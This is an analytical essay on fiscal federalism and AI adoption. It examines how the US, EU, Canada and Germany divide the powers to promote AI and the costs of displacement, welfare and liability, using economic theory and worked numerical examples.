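# Who Promotes AI Adoption and Who Pays for It in Federal Systems

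## What the mismatch is and how four systems divide the powers

In a federation, the central government and lower governments each make laws, raise taxes and spend money. Economists study this arrangement as fiscal federalism, which *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) defines as a structure in which several levels of government finance and provide public services. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through workplaces creates a problem for federations because the government best placed to speed AI adoption is often not the one that supports people who lose their work, or the one that writes the law on compensation for harm.

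The problem arises in three federations, the United States, Canada and Germany, and in the European Union, whose institutions make binding law for 27 member states although it is not a federation. In the three federations, the central government is the federal government, and the lower governments are the states, provinces, Länder (the German states) and municipalities. In the EU, the central level is the EU institutions and the lower level is the member states.

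### A layoff and its bills

Suppose the US federal government gives companies a tax deduction for AI software and discourages the states from regulating it. An insurer buys a system that reads claims, estimates damage and approves payments. The insurer then lays off 100 claims handlers in one state.

The example is invented but plausible. Acrisure, a US insurance broker, cut 2,250 jobs in May 2026 and cited AI, according to *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026). Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs across Europe for the same stated reason, according to *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Kahl, 2026). *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026) concludes from US labour statistics that companies' explanations warrant some caution.

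The state pays the first bill for the 100 handlers. Unemployment insurance collects contributions while people work and replaces part of their wage for a limited time if they lose their jobs. Each US state runs its own scheme under broad federal rules and taxes employers to fund it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) puts the average benefit in fiscal year 2025 at $464 a week and the average claim at 15.4 weeks, or about $7,100 per person. At those averages, the 100 handlers would draw roughly $715,000 from the state's account. If all of them used the full 26 weeks that most states allow, they would draw $1.2 million.

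The insurer repays some of this later. In most states, an employer's tax rate rises with the benefits its former staff have drawn, up to a maximum set by state law, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Other employers in the state cover what the insurer doesn't repay because of that maximum. The federal government collects a separate unemployment tax of at most $42 per worker per year, so it loses no more than $4,200 a year in revenue from the layoff.

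The federal treasury loses more through other taxes. Wages are subject to federal income tax and social security contributions, while several states do not tax wages at all, so most of the revenue lost with 100 salaries is federal. Any extra tax the insurer pays on higher profits offsets this loss, at least in part. On revenue, then, the federal government does not simply promote AI adoption and leave the states to pay for it.

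The benefits run out after about six months. Most of the handlers may have found work by then. Those who have not may apply for food aid, rent assistance, or Medicaid, the health insurance program for low-income people, which the federal and state governments fund together. In the second year, a homeowner whose storm claim the system wrongly rejected sues the insurer in state court under state law.

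### Promotion power and the costs of adoption

Promotion power is any power to speed AI adoption, including subsidies, public procurement, tax relief and lighter rules. It also includes the power to bar other governments from regulating, which costs the central government almost nothing.

Recent US policy has used several of these tools. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that America's AI Action Plan of 2025 contains more than ninety initiatives, and executive orders that year sought to speed AI deployment across the public sector. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) describes a December 2025 order that went further, directing federal agencies to find and challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous and linking federal money, including broadband funding, to states' regulatory stance.

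That order stopped short of preemption, in which a central law displaces lower-level law on the same matter. In the United States, preemption ordinarily takes an act of Congress. (EU lawyers call this the primacy of EU law, Canadian courts call it federal paramountcy, and Article 31 of the German constitution ranks federal law above Land law.) Ko and Stroud argue that the order has much the same effect, because legislators drop bills that might lose their state a grant or expose it to a lawsuit. Their evidence is a handful of stalled proposals, which could have stalled for other reasons. Congress has been slow to act. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing on AI before the midterm elections, except possibly a weak measure on electricity costs.

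Lower levels of government can also promote AI. US states offer their own incentives for data centres, and Ohio and Utah have moved to limit theirs or attach conditions, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. A state that subsidises AI and then supports its own unemployed at least pays for some of the consequences itself.

The costs that follow adoption fall into three kinds, which behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

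Displacement is the loss of a job or of hours because AI does the work. Its public costs are unemployment benefits, retraining and lost tax revenue. Who pays depends partly on how people leave. Allianz Partners expects to use severance agreements, early retirement and similar options, which shift some of the cost to the company and to pension schemes. In the United States, a worker who quits without good cause usually gets no unemployment benefit. Jobs that are never advertised fall outside the definition of displacement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for entry-level claims adjusters have halved since early 2024. A graduate who would have taken one of those jobs, and who has no recent earnings, cannot claim unemployment benefit, so any public cost falls on welfare budgets instead of the insurance fund. More broadly,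 US benefit claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026 data, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Researchers it cites attribute this to differences between state rules. Spending on unemployment benefits therefore understates the cost of job loss.

Longer-term welfare costs are social assistance, health care and housing support for people who do not recover their earnings. These costs come late and are hard to trace. A municipality that starts paying someone's rent eighteen months after a layoff cannot tell from the application form whether AI played a part.

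The third kind is harm. When a person qualifies for unemployment or poverty benefits, some government has to pay them, and the payment appears in its budget. No such entry appears when an AI system wrongly rejects a claim or leaks medical records. Someone has to pay for that harm only if they are liable, meaning that the law requires them to compensate the victim. If the law imposes no such duty, or the victim cannot prove which company was at fault, the victim bears the loss and no finance ministry records it. Part of the loss may appear in a public budget years later if the victim ends up on public health insurance or social assistance, but under another heading and often at another level of government.

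This makes liability easy to overlook in a dispute over money. A state can put a figure on higher unemployment benefit payments, but not on losing its power to make AI firms compensate people, because that cost moves from the firms to its residents. The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* makes the related point that if federal law contains no protection against discrimination in hiring, a ban on state rules leaves none. That argument doesn't establish how much harm would follow.

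### The mismatch defined

A mismatch exists when one government uses promotion power and a cost of the resulting adoption falls outside that government's budget. Its size is the share of the cost that falls outside. In the insurer example, the share is close to 100% for regular unemployment benefits, because state taxes pay for them, and well under half for lost tax on wages. Economists use the term vertical externality for a cost or gain that one level of government causes for another and leaves out of its own decision. The mismatch violates what the economist Mancur Olson called fiscal equivalence, the principle that the same group should decide on a measure, gain from it and pay for it.

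The definition needs an addition for harm caused by AI, because the cost may not fall on any government's budget. For harm, the mismatch is between the government that promotes AI and the government whose law decides whether victims get compensation.

### Deciding, paying and administering

One government can have the power to decide on a programme, another the duty to pay for it and a third the duty to administer it. Arguments about federalism go wrong when they treat these three roles as one. US unemployment insurance is a good example of the difference because it splits all three.

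In US unemployment insurance, federal law sets the broad requirements. Within them, each state decides the amount and duration of benefits and most of the conditions, collects the contributions and runs the offices, according to the Social Security Administration's *Unemployment Insurance*, an older description. There are 53 separate programmes, counting the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The maximum duration can be as short as 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, under certain economic conditions, and as long as 30 weeks in Massachusetts. When the economy is growing, the states fund 85% to 90% of all spending, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal share is mainly grants for running the offices.

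The division changes in recessions. Congress has created temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, most recently in 2020, when the federal government paid for the additional pandemic benefits and the states processed the claims. An essay from the Hoover Institution concludes from this and from Medicaid that many state liabilities have in practice become federal ones. That may hold for a severe crisis, but it is less clear that it would hold for AI. The standing federal programme of extended benefits starts only when unemployment in a state is high, and in fiscal year 2025 no state qualified. Gradual job losses in an otherwise growing economy would not trigger that programme and probably would not lead Congress to pass an emergency act, so the liability would stay with the states.

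Extended benefits, when they do start, are split fifty-fifty, so they resemble a matching grant, in which the central government covers a fixed share of what a lower government spends on a purpose. Under a 50% match, a state that spends $100 on retraining pays $50 itself, and the central payment rises automatically with the state's spending. A fixed grant does not rise with need. The unfunded mandate is the other extreme, a duty that one government places on another without the money to carry it out.

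### What the mismatch is not

Governments at different levels often disagree about AI, and most of these disagreements are unrelated to who pays. For example, a governor may distrust facial recognition that a president likes. A mismatch can also exist when the governments agree. A state government as keen on AI as the federal government still pays the benefits of the 100 claims handlers.

The patchwork of differing state rules is a separate complaint, and the one technology companies raise most often. If fifty states regulate AI in fifty ways, firms face higher compliance costs. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* leaves open whether the American patchwork is desirable. The usual proposed remedy, a single national rule, can make the mismatch worse. A federal law that replaced every state liability rule with a weaker one would end the patchwork but leave the states with the same displacement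 costs.

Lower governments are also often short of money for reasons unrelated to the central government, such as pension promises that they never funded. Such a shortage makes any new cost harder to bear, but it is not a mismatch. The test for a mismatch is whether the lower government's bill would be smaller if the central government had promoted AI less. Even a rich state with a full unemployment fund can therefore have a mismatch.

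### Who holds which power in the four systems

The table gives the main holder of each power, and nearly every cell omits exceptions. Germany appears both as a federation and, in the EU column, as one of the member states.

| | United States | European Union | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting AI adoption | Federal government; states add their own incentives | EU institutions and member states | Federal government and provinces | EU, federal government and Länder |
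| Regulating AI | Largely states, under federal pressure | EU, through its AI Act; member states share enforcement | Both levels, by subject | EU law, with national enforcement |
| Liability law | Mainly states | Mainly member states; EU rules on defective products | Mainly provinces | Federal civil code, plus EU rules on defective products |
| Unemployment insurance | States decide and pay regular benefits within federal rules | Member states | Federal government | Federal agency, from contributions |
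| Last-resort welfare | Split between federal government and states, by programme | Member states | Provinces, with federal transfers | Federal law; municipalities pay part of housing costs |
| Tax received below the centre, 2023 | 35% | 99% or more | 46% | 33% |

Of the four systems, the European Union has the widest separation. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) aims to spread AI through industry and the public sector. It covers eleven sectors, according to the summary in the OECD's *EU Apply AI Strategy* (2026), and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* mentions €1 billion in calls for funding. Unemployment benefit and social assistance remain national responsibilities. Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects member states' right to define the basic principles of their social security systems and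 forbids measures that significantly upset the finances of those systems. As worded, however, the protection covers only measures under that article, which concerns social policy. A programme to promote AI in industry rests on other articles, so the protection does not cover its effects on national unemployment funds.

In Canada and Germany, unlike in the United States, a national scheme pays the unemployment benefits of the claims handlers laid off in the insurer example. The level of government that promotes AI adoption therefore also runs the insurance against its most immediate consequence. The costs left to lower levels of government mostly arrive later. Canadian provinces pay for social assistance, and German municipalities pay part of the rent of long-term unemployed people. The two countries differ on liability, since a person harmed by a faulty AI system relies mainly on provincial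 law in Canada and on a federal code in Germany.

The tax shares come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and combine state and local receipts. The EU figures cover only the 22 member states that belong to the OECD, where levies collected for the EU make up between 0.3% and 1% of all taxes. The three federations are harder to rank than they appear in the table, because the OECD counts social security funds as a separate level of government, and in Germany those funds take 38% of all tax. Without them, the share of state and local governments is 46% in the United States, 52% in Canada and 53% in Germany, which moves Germany from last place to first. International Monetary Fund figures for 2019, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, are close to the shares without social security funds, at 47% for the United States and 55% for Canada.

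The German Länder get most of their revenue from shares of income tax and value added tax, but federal law sets the rates. A US state or Canadian province that faces a larger welfare bill can raise its own income or sales tax, though doing so is unpopular. A Land mostly has to cut other spending, borrow within tight limits or ask the federal government for more money.

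## What fiscal federalism theory says about who should decide and who should pay

Economists have long debated whether lower governments should pay for welfare at all. The best-known answers, published between 1959 and 2003, were developed with parks, schools and poor relief in mind. Applying them to AI takes some care because most of the theory concerns costs and benefits that cross the border between neighbouring states, whereas a central government that promotes AI passes costs down to the states.

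### When lower governments should decide for themselves

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates published the decentralization theorem, the starting point for most later work. Under the theorem, a country does at least as well when each state provides the amount of a public service, such as retraining, that its own residents want as when every state gets the same amount. It does better if residents of different states want different amounts. Clemens and Veuger (2023), in *Intergovernmental Grants and Policy Competition*, give two conditions for this result. The service must not affect people in other states, and central provision must not be cheaper. Oates also assumed that a central government would provide the same level everywhere.

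Suppose two states are the same size. At the going price, residents of state A want 30 retraining places and residents of state B want 10. A central government that has to treat them alike chooses 20 for each. State A then has too few places, and state B pays for places its residents don't think are worth the money.

Much of the argument depends on that last assumption, because a central government that could vary the service could copy whatever the two states had chosen and so do no worse. The usual defence is that local officials know more about what residents want. Clemens and Veuger cite a study from Malawi in which local chiefs directed aid to households that made productive use of it, despite some nepotism. They add that local knowledge helps most where voters can punish bad performance. They speculate that weak electoral competition may be one reason several US state agencies struggled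 to process unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

The EU's legal principle of subsidiarity resembles the theorem. Under it, member states keep a task unless EU action is necessary. Agrawal and colleagues describe the principle as mainly a legal and political idea that may not give a clear answer on economic grounds.

Retraining for displaced workers fits Oates's conditions fairly well, since a state with many insurers needs different courses from a state with many car plants. Promoting AI does not fit them, because a federal tax deduction changes hiring in every state at once.

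### Matching those who gain with those who pay

Fiscal equivalence deals with services whose benefits cross borders. According to Clemens and Veuger, Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, stressed that meeting the principle depends on where jurisdictions' boundaries lie. If a jurisdiction is too small, outsiders benefit without paying, and its voters buy too little of the service. If it is too large, people who gain nothing have to contribute and may vote the service down. A bus line and an army serve areas of very different sizes, so Olson saw a case for many levels of government.

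Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, called much the same idea the principle of reciprocity and extended it to taxes. A state violates it by making outsiders pay for services that its residents enjoy, for example by taxing companies that outsiders own.

Under fiscal equivalence, those who gain from AI adoption should pay its costs. If a federal tax deduction for AI lowers insurance premiums across the country, taxpayers across the country should support the claims handlers who lose their jobs, even if all of them live in one state. The case for national payment is weaker if most of the gain goes to the shareholders and customers of that state's insurers. Applying the principle therefore requires measuring where the gains from AI go, which is hard. The principle also gives reason to suspect that a government will push adoption too fast if it doesn't bear the costs, although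 that depends on how much weight it gives to costs outside its budget.

Liability is a harder case. When a state makes AI vendors compensate injured residents, shareholders and customers elsewhere bear part of the cost, so by Musgrave's reasoning the state may set the duty too high. But a strict rule in a large state may also lead vendors to sell a safer product everywhere, and a state that ignores this benefit to outsiders may set the duty too low. We can't tell from the principle which effect is larger.

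### Redistribution and stabilisation

Fiscal equivalence cannot apply to support for the poor, because the people who pay for it are by design not the people who receive it. Musgrave therefore treated redistribution separately. He divided government into three functions: allocation (providing services), distribution (adjusting incomes) and stabilisation (limiting recessions and inflation). Textbooks still follow this division, as *Public Sector Economics Chapter Summaries* (Tresch, 2008) does. Musgrave assigned distribution and stabilisation to the central government.

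Musgrave's argument on distribution depends on mobility. Suppose one state taxes high earners to pay generous support to displaced workers. Some high earners leave and some poor people arrive. The remaining taxpayers face a larger bill, and the state cuts the support. Redistribution therefore has to be uniform across the area in which capital and labour move easily. In the United States, that area is the whole country. In the EU, capital crosses borders more readily than workers do, so Musgrave's test doesn't settle whether the EU or its member states should redistribute.

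He said little about stabilisation except that macroeconomic problems "by their very nature must be handled at the central level". The usual reasoning is that a state cannot set interest rates, and that much of its spending to keep people in work goes on goods from other states. Agrawal and colleagues report a related rule that lower governments should tax things that move and fluctuate little, while the central government should tax things that are unevenly spread or useful for stabilisation. Profits from AI are likely to be mobile and concentrated in a few places, so under this rule the central government should tax them.

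Musgrave also described what happens if the central government leaves support for poor people to local authorities. The local authority becomes the "social conscience of last resort", and its welfare costs rise as local incomes and its tax base shrink. Better-off residents face higher taxes and leave, which shrinks the base further. He thought wealthy suburbs should pay for the city services they use, but that neighbouring Westchester County had no more duty to address New York City's poverty than Hawaii or Alaska did. If the central government would not support poor people directly, he wanted it at least to transfer money to poor communities.

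Mark Pauly objected in 1973 that poverty relief can be a local public good. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise his argument, well-off Californians may care about poor people in California, whom they see regularly, and much less about poor people in Ohio. Every Californian who wants less poverty in the state then gains when another Californian pays to reduce it. Pauly in effect applied Oates's argument to welfare, concluding that states whose residents care more about poor people there should be free to do more for them.

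Pauly and Musgrave can both be right, since Pauly's point is about what residents want and Musgrave's is about what their state can sustain. A state's voters may favour generous support and still not get it because their government fears migration. According to Agrawal and colleagues, most studies of US welfare before the 1990s reforms found that some recipients moved to places with higher benefits. Other studies found that governments look at their neighbours when they set benefits or income taxes. These findings make Musgrave's mechanism plausible, but they do not show that migration forced large cuts.

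When workers are displaced, the mobility of employers probably matters more than the mobility of workers. Laid-off Americans claim unemployment benefits from the state where they worked, so moving to a more generous state after the layoff does not raise their benefits. But employers, who pay the tax that funds those benefits, can choose where to hire.

### The matching-grant rule

A matching grant corrects for benefits that lower governments would otherwise ignore, while leaving the decision to them. Oates recommended it for services that spill over to neighbours, and David Wildasin showed in 1991 that it can also correct for states keeping welfare low because they fear migration.

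Let B be the total benefit of one more unit of a programme and C its cost. For the country as a whole, the programme should grow until B has fallen to C. If a share b of the benefit goes to people outside the state, the state counts only (1 − b)B, so it stops when (1 − b)B = C, while B is still larger than C. If the central government pays a share b of the cost, the state pays only (1 − b)C and stops when (1 − b)B = (1 − b)C. The factor (1 − b) cancels out, leaving B = C, so the state chooses the efficient level without being ordered to.

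Suppose a state can retrain displaced workers in groups of 100, at $1 million per group. Later groups bring less benefit because the most promising candidates go first. People outside the state receive 40% of the benefit, partly because some graduates move away and partly because graduates' higher wages raise federal income tax revenue.

| Group | Total benefit ($ million) | Benefit inside the state | State's cost without a grant | State's cost with a 40% grant |
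|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The country gains from paying for four groups. Without the grant, the state pays for only two, because the third would cost it $1 million and bring its residents only $0.9 million. With the grant, it pays for four but not the fifth, which would cost more than the country would gain.

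If the central government pays a share b of total cost, it adds b/(1 − b) dollars to each dollar the state spends from its own money, so a 40% share adds 67 cents. The top-up grows without limit as b approaches 1. At that point a grant no longer makes sense, and the central government should run the programme itself. The correct grant can also be negative. Agrawal and colleagues report calculations from US data for six policy areas, in which the correct top-up was highest for school education and lowest for state subsidies to attract firms. The rate for those subsidies was negative because one state often gains a firm at another's expense. State incentives for data centres appear to be an example.

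The rule assumes that the central government knows b, that the state acts in its residents' interest, and that the grant is spent as intended. Agrawal and colleagues warn, however, that governments may relabel other spending to collect the money. The prediction that matching raises spending has reasonable support. When Canada's federal government capped its matching payments to some provinces, those provinces cut spending on the affected programmes relative to provinces without a cap. Clemens and Veuger cite similar findings for US welfare and Medicaid. But they point out that a rise in spending could mean either that the state had been doing too little or that it was now spending other people's money too freely.

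Musgrave preferred matching grants to fixed ones because a state can use a fixed grant to cut taxes. In practice, most fixed grants seem to go into extra public spending, which economists call the flypaper effect because the money sticks with the government that receives it. So a fixed grant may do more for displaced workers than Musgrave feared, if the state spends it on them.

In some other models, states solve the problem by paying one another, without the central government. Agrawal and colleagues regard these as exceptions. Such bargains would do little about costs that result from a central decision to promote AI.

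### What a central legislature does with the money

The standard remedy for large spillovers is to move the decision to the central government. In *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, Besley and Coate (2003) asked what happens when a legislature of local representatives makes that decision.

Their measure of spillovers, k, is the weight that people give to the neighbouring state's programme. It runs from 0, when they care only about their own, to 0.5, when they care equally about both. If state A wants three times as many places as state B, and the central government must provide a uniform level, as Oates assumed, the states do better on their own as long as k is below about 0.20. Above that, they lose more by ignoring each other's benefit than they would from uniformity. If the two states want the same number of places, central provision is better whenever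 there is any spillover.

Besley and Coate then let the legislature choose a different level for each state and pay for everything from a common tax. In one version, a representative picked at random, with equal odds for each state, decides alone. Without spillovers, that representative chooses twice what the state would buy for itself, since the other state pays half, and gives the other state nothing. Spillovers reduce this imbalance, because a representative whose voters benefit from the neighbour's programme has a reason to fund it. Under this arrangement, the spillover level at which centralisation becomes worthwhile rises from 0.20 to about 0.38 for states A and B, and from zero to about 0.32 for two identical states. These figures use the formulas in Simpson's (2020) slides on the model, *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, and their exact values depend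 on the model's formula for benefits.

Cooperation among legislators does not remove the problem. If legislators maximise their joint benefit, voters have a reason to elect representatives who want more spending than the voters do, because other states share the cost. This leads to too much spending when spillovers are small.

Larger spillovers may not always strengthen the case for centralisation. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) describes a situation in which states spend more when they decide for themselves than the centre would. Larger spillovers then let residents benefit more from their neighbours' high spending, which can reduce the advantage of centralisation.

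A national adjustment fund for displaced workers could go to the districts of influential legislators rather than to places with layoffs. Clemens and Veuger list several studies in which political representation affected where federal money went. They favour automatic formulas over emergency packages, which they think tend to get both the size and the distribution of aid wrong.

### Sharing risk between regions

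Even a state that ought to pay its own costs may want insurance against a very bad year. Suppose two states each face an independent 10% chance each year of a slump that costs $1 billion. If they agree to split all losses, each still pays $100 million a year on average, but its chance of losing a full $1 billion falls from 10% to 1%. Splitting losses works less well if AI displaces workers in every state at once. A central government can help then, but mainly by borrowing, which spreads the cost over time.

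Tabellini and Persson (1996), in *Federal Fiscal Constitutions*, studied how such insurance affects states' behaviour. In their model, local policy affects the chance of a slump, and federal policy spreads the resulting loss across states. Suppose a state can halve its risk with a retraining programme that costs $30 million a year and saves $50 million a year on average. A state on its own would run the programme. In the two-state pool, half the saving goes to the neighbour, so the state keeps only $25 million, less than the programme costs, and doesn't run it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people or governments to take less care.

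Musgrave (1961), in *Approaches to a Fiscal Theory of Political Federalism*, worked out an extreme case in which the central government equalises what all states spend. A state that raises an extra dollar in tax then keeps only a dollar divided by the number of states, or two cents if there are 50. Tax effort could fall towards zero everywhere. To avoid this, he based transfers on what a state could raise at a standard tax rate, so that its actual rate has no effect on what it receives. He recognised that this would make states that make an effort subsidise states that make none.

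Persson and Tabellini found that centralising functions and power can reduce moral hazard under suitable institutions, on the logic that a government that carries the loss should also control the policies that affect it. In a companion article with the same main title, *Federal Fiscal Constitutions*, Persson and Tabellini (1996) add that in practice there is a trade-off between sharing risk and redistributing income. For instance, a state with permanently higher risk keeps drawing more from the pool than it pays in.

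In the model, the state takes the risk and the federation pays for it. Part of this argument reverses when the federal government promotes AI, because it then raises the risk itself, and making it pay for the consequences gives it a reason to be careful. But states also affect how many people stay unemployed, through retraining, job placement and their own subsidies. They would lose their reason to prevent long unemployment if the federal government paid for everything, and the federal government would have no reason to count displacement as a cost if the states did. Sharing the bill gives both levels of government some incentive, though a weaker one than paying in full would.

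### Why expected rescues weaken saving

A state can also get insurance that nobody has formally promised. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned firms that counted on the government to cover their losses, and economists later applied it to lower levels of government.

A state has less reason to save for unemployment benefits in good years if it expects the central government to cover more of any shortfall in a recession. If it expects the central government to cover 70%, each dollar it saves reduces the rescue by 70 cents, so it gives up a dollar of spending or tax cuts for only 30 cents of extra protection.

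The central government would like to announce in advance that it will not help states in a recession, but few people would believe it, because refusing would mean cutting off the unemployed and deepening the slump. Clemens and Veuger say this tempts states to "raid the fiscal commons", since residents of other states cover part of the cost. They see balanced budget rules as one protection. Such rules limit debt but do not by themselves make a state build a reserve.

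Low reserves alone do not prove that a state expects a rescue. *When Are State Liabilities Federal Liabilities?* (Rauh and Ludwig, 2024) reports that 31 US states had unemployment funds below the federal solvency standard in the quarter before the 2008 financial crisis began. Employers' resistance to higher payroll taxes could explain much of the shortfall.

### Predictions for AI adoption

The theories differ on which mistake lower governments will make. Musgrave's mobility argument implies that they will spend too little on displaced workers, because taxpayers can leave. Work on shared funding and expected bailouts implies that they will spend too much of other people's money or save too little of their own. A state that pays unemployment benefits for only a short time and has an empty unemployment fund fits both accounts, so a test has to measure benefits and reserves separately. Musgrave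 would have the central government pay for redistribution, but Besley and Coate give reasons to doubt that the money would go where it is needed.

Five predictions follow that evidence could contradict:

1. Lower governments that pay for support from their own taxes will offer less of it where employers and high earners can easily leave. If generosity turns out to have no relation to mobility, Pauly's view gains ground.
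2. Lower governments will spend more per displaced worker when the central government pays a fixed share of the cost than when it pays a fixed sum, and they will cut back if it caps its share.
3. The central government will step in when unemployment jumps in many places at once, but not when AI displaces the same number of people over ten years. Emergency funding for slow displacement would count against this.
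4. Reserves will be thinner where lower governments have seen rescues before, and thicker where the central government lacks the money or the legal power to rescue them.
5. Aid that a central legislature hands out case by case will follow political influence more closely than job losses, and aid under a fixed formula will follow job losses more closely.

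## Does a government that escapes the costs push adoption too fast?

The argument that a central government will speed up AI adoption too much if lower governments pay for the consequences has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The central government controls how fast AI spreads.
2. It receives a larger share of the gains from adoption than of the costs.
3. It weighs mainly its own share of both.
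4. Faster adoption raises the cost of adjustment more than proportionally, so doubling the speed more than doubles the cost.
5. The central government therefore chooses a higher speed than is best for the country.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, but each of them is open to doubt.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let a be the speed of adoption. The country gains 100a from it and pays 50a² in adjustment costs, such as unemployment benefits, retraining and lost tax. As speed increases, gains grow at a constant rate of 100, while costs grow at a rate of 100a. The two rates are equal at a speed of 1, where the net gain peaks at 50.

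Now suppose the central government receives 60% of the gains and pays 30% of the costs, while lower governments receive and pay the rest. The central government's net gain is 60a − 15a², so it prefers a speed of 2. Lower governments' net gain is 40a − 35a², so they prefer a speed of about 0.57.

| Who chooses | Speed | Country's net gain | Central government's part | Lower governments' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
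| A government that counts everything | 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The central government | 2 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Lower governments | 0.57 | 40.8 | 29.4 | 11.4 |

By choosing 2 instead of 1, the central government gains 15 for itself and costs lower governments 65.

The speed a government chooses depends only on the ratio of its share of the gains to its share of the costs. With a share g of the gains and a share c of the costs, it chooses the speed a that maximises 100ga − 50ca², which is g/c. A government with 6% of the gains and 3% of the costs therefore also chooses 2, and one with 10% of each chooses 1, the best speed. The central government doesn't have to bear most of the costs to choose well, as long as its share of the costs equals its share of the gains.

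If r is the ratio g/c, the country's net gain is 50 − 50(r − 1)². A small imbalance does little harm. At a ratio of 1.2 the country loses 2 of the possible 50, at 1.5 it loses 12.5, and at 2 it loses all 50. Adopting too slowly does as much harm as adopting too fast in this example, since the country also loses 12.5 at a ratio of 0.5.

### Who sets the speed

Employers decide whether to buy AI, and they may set the pace of adoption more than any government does. The US federal government can lower the price through full expensing, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment at once. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed denying it to certain AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The Tax Foundation objects that this may drive investment overseas. That would slow data centre construction in the United States, but not necessarily AI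 use, because an American insurer can use computers in another country.

Suppose firms in the example would reach a speed of 1.3 on their own, and the central government can move that up or down by 0.2. It raises the speed to 1.5, for a net gain of 37.5. A government that counted every cost and benefit would slow firms to 1.1, for a net gain of 49.5. The mismatch then costs the country 12, not 50. Much of the harm in this version arises because the central government fails to restrain firms, which also ignore costs that fall on others.

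US states promote AI too, and they compete to do so. According to News From The States, 38 of them offer tax incentives specifically for data centres. Most states exempt the equipment from sales tax, which is worth a lot because some of it has to be replaced after only three years. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. In Illinois, the exemption can last 20 years and covers local as well as state sales taxes, so the state's decision also costs its municipalities money.

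Several states badly underestimated the cost of their data center tax breaks. Bloomberg Tax reports that Texas expected to lose $130 million in fiscal year 2025 but lost more than $1 billion, and that Virginia lost $1.6 billion, about 16 times its early annual projections. Ohio projected a loss of $136 million for fiscal year 2025 but lost nearly $1.6 billion, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*.

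These sums don't measure how much the exemptions speed up AI. Opponents point to signs that companies would build many data centres without tax breaks, according to Moore's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). If so, the states lose the money and do little to speed up AI. If an exemption does attract a data centre, the state would not have collected most of the forgone tax anyway, and a data centre drawn from a neighbouring state adds nothing to the national total. In *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026), the National Taxpayers Union rejects the word "subsidy" because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax.

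The local gains are modest. Hong describes a Georgia Tech study that found employment rose about 3.5% and wages 5% when a data centre opened, but electricity prices also rose about 5%. Brookings, a think tank, found no effect on wages.

A data centre in Virginia can run the software that replaces claims handlers in Ohio. The host state gets the construction work and whatever tax it still collects, but most of the job losses happen elsewhere. The host state's ratio of gains to costs may therefore be well above 1, even though the ratio for all states together is below 1. Lower governments that compete for data centres may push adoption as hard as the central government does, rather than choose the cautious 0.57 in the example.

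States also compete by offering light rules. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues observe in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that differing rules raise firms' costs but also give firms leverage over states that want their business. For example, technology companies have lobbied states for protection against customers' privacy lawsuits. Residents bear the cost of such protection, so it doesn't strain the state's budget.

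About two dozen of the 38 states with tax breaks for data centres were considering cutting them in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* reports that Ohio paused new exemptions despite business groups' warnings that investment would go to other states, and that Illinois and Arizona followed. Virginia kept its exemption but introduced a tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). The timing suggests that governments do respond to costs in their own budgets, although residents' anger about electricity prices probably contributed to these changes.

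Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wants a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local incentive for a data centre, so that companies would gain nothing from the incentives (Staver, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). The tax would be an extreme form of the negative matching grant that theory recommends for state subsidies to firms, and the central government would be using it to slow promotion by state and local governments.

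A single large state can also slow adoption beyond its borders. Critics quoted in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* argue that California's rules tend to become the national standard because so many AI companies are based there and its market is so large. If lower governments with the shares in the example set the speed for everyone, the country would lose about 9 of the possible 50 because cheaper services would arrive later. But California's many AI companies also give it an unusually large share of the gains, so its ratio may not be low.

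### Who receives the gains and who pays the costs

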